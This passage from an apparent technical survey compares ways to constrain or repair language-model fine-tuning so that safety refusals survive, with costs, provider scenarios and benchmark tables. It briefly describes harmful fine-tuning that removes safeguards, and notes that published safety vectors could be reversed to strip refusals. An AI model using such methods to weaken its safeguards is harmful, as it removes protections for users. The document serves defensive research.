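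| Safe Delta | No | Yes | No | No | Activations from harmful prompts | Choosing which changes to keep | Both |
| TRACE | No | Yes | Repair adapter | No | Repair adapter | One addition | Both |
| Safety Direction Adapter | No | Yes | No | No | One direction per block | One addition | Both |

### Where the inputs come from

Four of the methods need the base weights to compute the alignment matrix. The company that trained the model has these weights, but others can get them only if the company has released them. If it hasn't, Safe LoRA can use a harmfully fine-tuned copy of the aligned model instead. This worked about as well in Hsu and colleagues' test. Each alignment matrix is as large as the layer it describes. At 16 bits per number, the matrix for a layer with 4,096 rows and columns takes up about 34 MB, so the matrices for the 64 layers that Hsu and colleagues adapted would take up about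 2.1 GB. They keep the matrices on disk and load them onto the GPU one layer at a time.

Methods that use harmful prompts vary widely in how many they need. SPF needs only a single refusal, while Zhang and colleagues report that GuardSpace needs 200 to 300 prompts. They also built versions of GuardSpace's projector from three different prompt collections and from a mixture of them. Every version was safer and more accurate than AsFT on maths, so a provider probably doesn't need to find an ideal collection.

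For RESTA, LSSF and IRR, the provider must collect harmful answers as well as prompts, train a deliberately unsafe model on those answers and keep that model secure. SafeMERGE needs refusals instead, which are easier to handle.

SaLoRA and IRR also need examples of the customer's task. SaLoRA uses them to build its starting adapter, and IRR uses them to make up for the changes it removes. A company that runs the fine-tuning has this data, but one that receives only the finished model usually doesn't.

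The table's distinction between methods for adapters and methods for full training matters less for repairs than it may appear. If someone adds an adapter to the aligned weights and publishes only the sum, subtracting the aligned weights recovers the adapter's update, BA, apart from rounding errors. A singular value decomposition then splits BA into two thin matrices again. This requires knowing exactly which aligned model the training started from.

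### One-off costs and costs that recur

For a service with many customers, a slow one-time preparation step can use less compute overall than a small addition to every job. CWAC's autoencoder took about 6.5 hours to train, and WSR-Tune's rotation took about ten minutes. Spread over 100 jobs, that is about four minutes per job for CWAC and six seconds for WSR-Tune. Work added to every job doesn't shrink in this way. AsFT lengthened training by 7.5%, SPF used 28% more GPU time, and SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as plain LoRA. CWAC also adds work to every job because it processes harmful prompts at each training step.

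GuardSpace's layers compute BAPx for every token, where B and A are the LoRA matrices, P is the projector and x is the token's activation. The order of multiplication determines how much computation the projector adds to each training step. Multiplying each x by a 4,096 × 4,096 projector would take about as much arithmetic as the frozen layer itself. If the provider instead multiplies A by P once per training step, the projection takes r/n times as much arithmetic, where r is the rank of A and n is the number of tokens in the batch. With GuardSpace's rank of 128 and 8,192 tokens, that is 1/64 as much. After training, the provider can store AP in place of A, so running the model takes no more computation than with plain LoRA.

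Repairs themselves take seconds. Seth and colleagues timed three of them on a Llama-3B model that they had fine-tuned on patient consultations, after choosing a strength for each:

| Model | Refusal rate, HarmBench | Refusal rate, AdvBench | Medical exam accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
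| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

Finding a good strength takes much longer than applying it. If a provider tries five strengths and tests each on 1,840 harmful prompts, the number Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, it must generate and judge 9,200 responses and also test task accuracy. These tests are hard to skip because, even at its chosen strength, RESTA made this model refuse fewer AdvBench requests and lowered its medical accuracy.

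A reliable default threshold would spare the provider most of this work. The best thresholds in *SafeMERGE* were all close to 0.7, and a threshold chosen for one model on 20% of the data and tested on the rest was also about 0.7. But the threshold that worked for the medical model was 0.95. A provider that starts from the published default would still need to test the result for each job.

Training-time constraints also have settings, such as AsFT's penalty strength λ, and changing one means repeating the training. GuardSpace has no penalty strength to set, but the provider still chooses the prompts and how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero. The provider can make these choices once for all customers but should still test each finished model.

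When the provider replaces its aligned model, it must rebuild the projector because the new model produces different activations. This drawback of constraints also applies to most repairs. RESTA's vector, SafeMERGE's adapter and TRACE's adapter are each specific to one aligned model. Averaging is the main exception because it needs only the two sets of weights.

A provider might also rebuild the projector for the same model, for instance after discovering a new type of harmful request. It wouldn't have to retrain existing customers' adapters, because it could multiply each finished update by the new projector. The adapters would lose any task skill that relied on the removed directions, so the provider would have to test for that.

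### A closed service can impose either

A company that sells LoRA fine-tuning of its own model and never releases the weights has every input in the table, including the customer's data. It can apply a constraint that customers can't switch off, test the finished adapter, repair it if necessary and refuse to deploy it if the repair fails. It may not know how the customer defines success, but it can set aside part of the uploaded data to estimate task accuracy.

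GuardSpace's projector would suit such a service well because preparation happens once and each customer still gets an ordinary adapter. It also handles repeated jobs neatly. If a customer fine-tunes the model twice under the same exact projector, the combined effect on the sampled harmful activations is

(ΔW₁P + ΔW₂P)X = 0

Neither fine-tuning job affects these activations, so the two together don't either. But the customer's next job can undo a repair, so the provider has to test the model and repair it again.

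Services often keep one copy of the aligned model in memory and load each customer's small adapter when a request arrives. Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and SafeMERGE fit this arrangement because they can return an adapter. RESTA adds a vector as large as the whole model, but if every customer gets the same vector at the same strength, the provider can add it to the shared weights once and load the adapters on top. The provider needs separate copies of the model only if customers need different strengths.

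This section describes what a provider could do. Researchers tested these methods with research code and mostly on open models, so the tests don't show that any commercial service constrains customers' training or repairs their models. Readers can check a service's own documentation for whether it screens the data before training, changes how training works, or tests the finished model before deployment. A service may do one of these without the others. For example, it may screen uploads but still run ordinary fine-tuning.

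Outsiders can test whether a service's safeguards work, even if the company doesn't disclose them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got past whatever safeguards OpenAI's service had by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, but that result doesn't show what OpenAI does now.

### A company that releases weights can impose neither

Once a company has released its weights, users can fine-tune them on their own computers without constraints or repairs. The company can still make protection easier for users who want it. Releasing the base model alongside the aligned one lets these users apply Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, SafeMERGE and AsFT. The company could also publish a GuardSpace projector or a SafeMERGE adapter, so that users wouldn't have to collect harmful prompts or train anything extra.

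Some of these aids could also help people remove safeguards. RESTA's vector is the clearest case, because anyone with the aligned weights can compute

W_aligned − S = W_harmful

Publishing the vector therefore amounts to publishing the harmful twin. Han and Takahashi warn that their own patch poses a similar risk, because applying it with the opposite sign could weaken refusals. They recommend reviewing such files for misuse and releasing them in stages. The added danger may be modest, since someone with the weights can already remove refusals with a little harmful fine-tuning, but a ready-made file would make that step unnecessary. A SafeMERGE adapter or a projector built from harmful prompts seems less risky to publish, though an attacker could try to learn from those too.

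A licence can forbid users from weakening a model's safeguards, as the licence for Seth and colleagues' library and models does. This gives the provider legal grounds to object but doesn't technically prevent users from doing so. The remaining technical option is to harden the model before release, but the hardening methods tested so far still let many harmful responses through.

### A host of finished models can only repair

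A third kind of provider hosts models that others have fine-tuned, or downloads them to use in its own products. It can't constrain training that has already happened, and it may not know what data the training used. It can test a model, repair it, or decline to run it.

Seth and colleagues suggest starting with a weight repair that takes little compute if the host can edit the model and has compatible reference models. If that isn't enough, they suggest Safe LoRA or further training with NPO. They based this advice on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and they note that it might not apply to a stranger's model with no training records.

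Han and Takahashi designed Safety Direction Adapter for that situation. The host prepares one small patch for each aligned model and adds it to any model fine-tuned from it. Preparation starts by running harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned model and recording the activations at the last token before the response. In each block of the network, the average for harmless prompts is subtracted from the average for harmful ones, and the result is scaled to length one. This gives a direction v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

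ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

The host adds it to the two matrices in each block that write to the model's running internal state. On the aligned model itself, the effect on an input x is

vᵀ(W + ΔW)x = (1 + λ) · vᵀWx

At λ = 0.2, each of these matrices writes 20% more along v and the same as before in every other direction. This should make harmful prompts easier to distinguish in later layers.

Suppose a layer's aligned weights have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and v is (1, 0). The patch has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0). On the input (1, 0), the aligned layer's output along v is 2. The patch adds 0.4 to the fine-tuned layer's output along v, raising it to 1.4 if fine-tuning had lowered it to 1, or to 2.4 if fine-tuning had left it at 2. Like RESTA, the method adds the same patch however much damage fine-tuning did, so it can repair too little in one model and overshoot in another.

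The method needs no base model, harmful twin or customer data. Finding the directions for a model with 1 to 2 billion weights took about 6,000 prompts and one to two minutes on one older GPU. The patch has rank one, so the host can store it as a tiny LoRA adapter and remove it if it causes problems.

Han and Takahashi tested it on public models from four families, using 15 benchmarks. The table gives average scores for the aligned model, the fine-tuned models and the patched models, in that order. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The first two measures are 100 minus the attack success rate, and the third is the percentage of harmless requests the model accepts.

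| Family | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 → 50.9 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 56.1 → 59.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 → 27.9 | 16.9 → 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 → 68.2 | 62.3 → 60.1 → 69.0 | 46.4 → 26.3 → 24.4 | 31.2 → 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 → 66.0 → 67.2 | 74.9 → 66.6 → 70.5 | 35.1 → 31.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 23.1 → 24.7 |
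| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 → 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.6 → 69.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 43.0 → 40.5 |

The patch improved both safety scores in every family, but it also made models in every family refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen-27B it raised safety on harmful requests by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of harmless ones by 7.6. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from models becoming more likely to refuse anything that sounds alarming. The tests also don't include the tasks the models were fine-tuned for, so a host would have to check separately whether a patched model still does those tasks well.

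One of the eight "fine-tuned" models in the Llama-1B average is the pretrained base model, which was never safety-trained. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

Han and Takahashi compared the patch on the same eight models with RESTA and with SafetyLock, which adds safety directions to a model's activations while it runs. RESTA raised the safety score on harmful requests to 56.7, less than the patch's 59.3, but slightly increased acceptance of harmless requests, to 31.6%. SafetyLock reached a safety score of 56.6 but accepted only 16.2% of harmless requests. The patch and RESTA had the same average over all four scores, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter more and whether the host is willing to train a harmful twin.

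Three of the Llama-1B models scored 1 to 2 points lower overall after the patch, which the averages don't show. For one of them, replacing the harmless prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. The original harmless prompts came largely from tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting their average may have pushed the patch away from those behaviours. Choices such as which harmless prompts to use therefore need testing, even though the method involves no training.

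The safety scores are uncertain. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. The directions also came from other prompts in the same benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to different kinds of requests. Han and Takahashi didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model.

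The host has to test each model before and after applying the patch. How far fine-tuning had turned the refusal direction didn't reliably predict how much a model had degraded or how much the patch would help, even though the cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 within the Llama-1B family. The developers' descriptions of their models weren't a reliable guide either.

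### Using a constraint and a repair together

A closed service could constrain every job, test the results and repair only the models that fail. The repair would have to differ from the constraint. Since P² = P, projecting a GuardSpace adapter again with the same projector changes nothing. Adding a RESTA vector would change something, because on the sampled harmful activations the layer's output becomes

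(W + ΔW·P + γS)X = WX + γSX

The customer's update has no effect on these prompts, so the safety vector S acts on the aligned model's own output. The provider must add S after the projection because SPX = 0, meaning that projecting S would remove the part of it that acts on these prompts.

The two-weight model used to study timing roughly shows what to expect from a soft constraint followed by a projection. The soft penalty at λ = 1 led to weights of (1.33, 0.33), with a task loss of 0.11 and harm of 0.47. Setting the second weight to zero afterwards gives (1.33, 0), with a task loss of 0.28 and harm of 0.36. This is less harm than constraining strictly throughout (0.45) and a lower task loss than projecting after free training (0.5). But training under a strict constraint also passes through (1.33, 0), so stopping it early would give the same result. In this simple case, the combination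 is a convenient compromise but doesn't improve the trade-off.

None of the comparisons so far combined a constraint with a repair. The nearest result comes from Seth and colleagues, who combined a weight repair with steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs. They had fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it stopped refusing adversarial requests that conflicted with fair-lending rules. In that test, 95.8% of its responses cited protected attributes such as sex or religion. The repair raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, and steering raised it to 97.5%, with no loss in the quality of its loan decisions. Protected attributes still appeared in 83.3% of responses after both steps, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. A provider that tested the model only on general harmful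 requests would have concluded that the combination had made it safer than the original.
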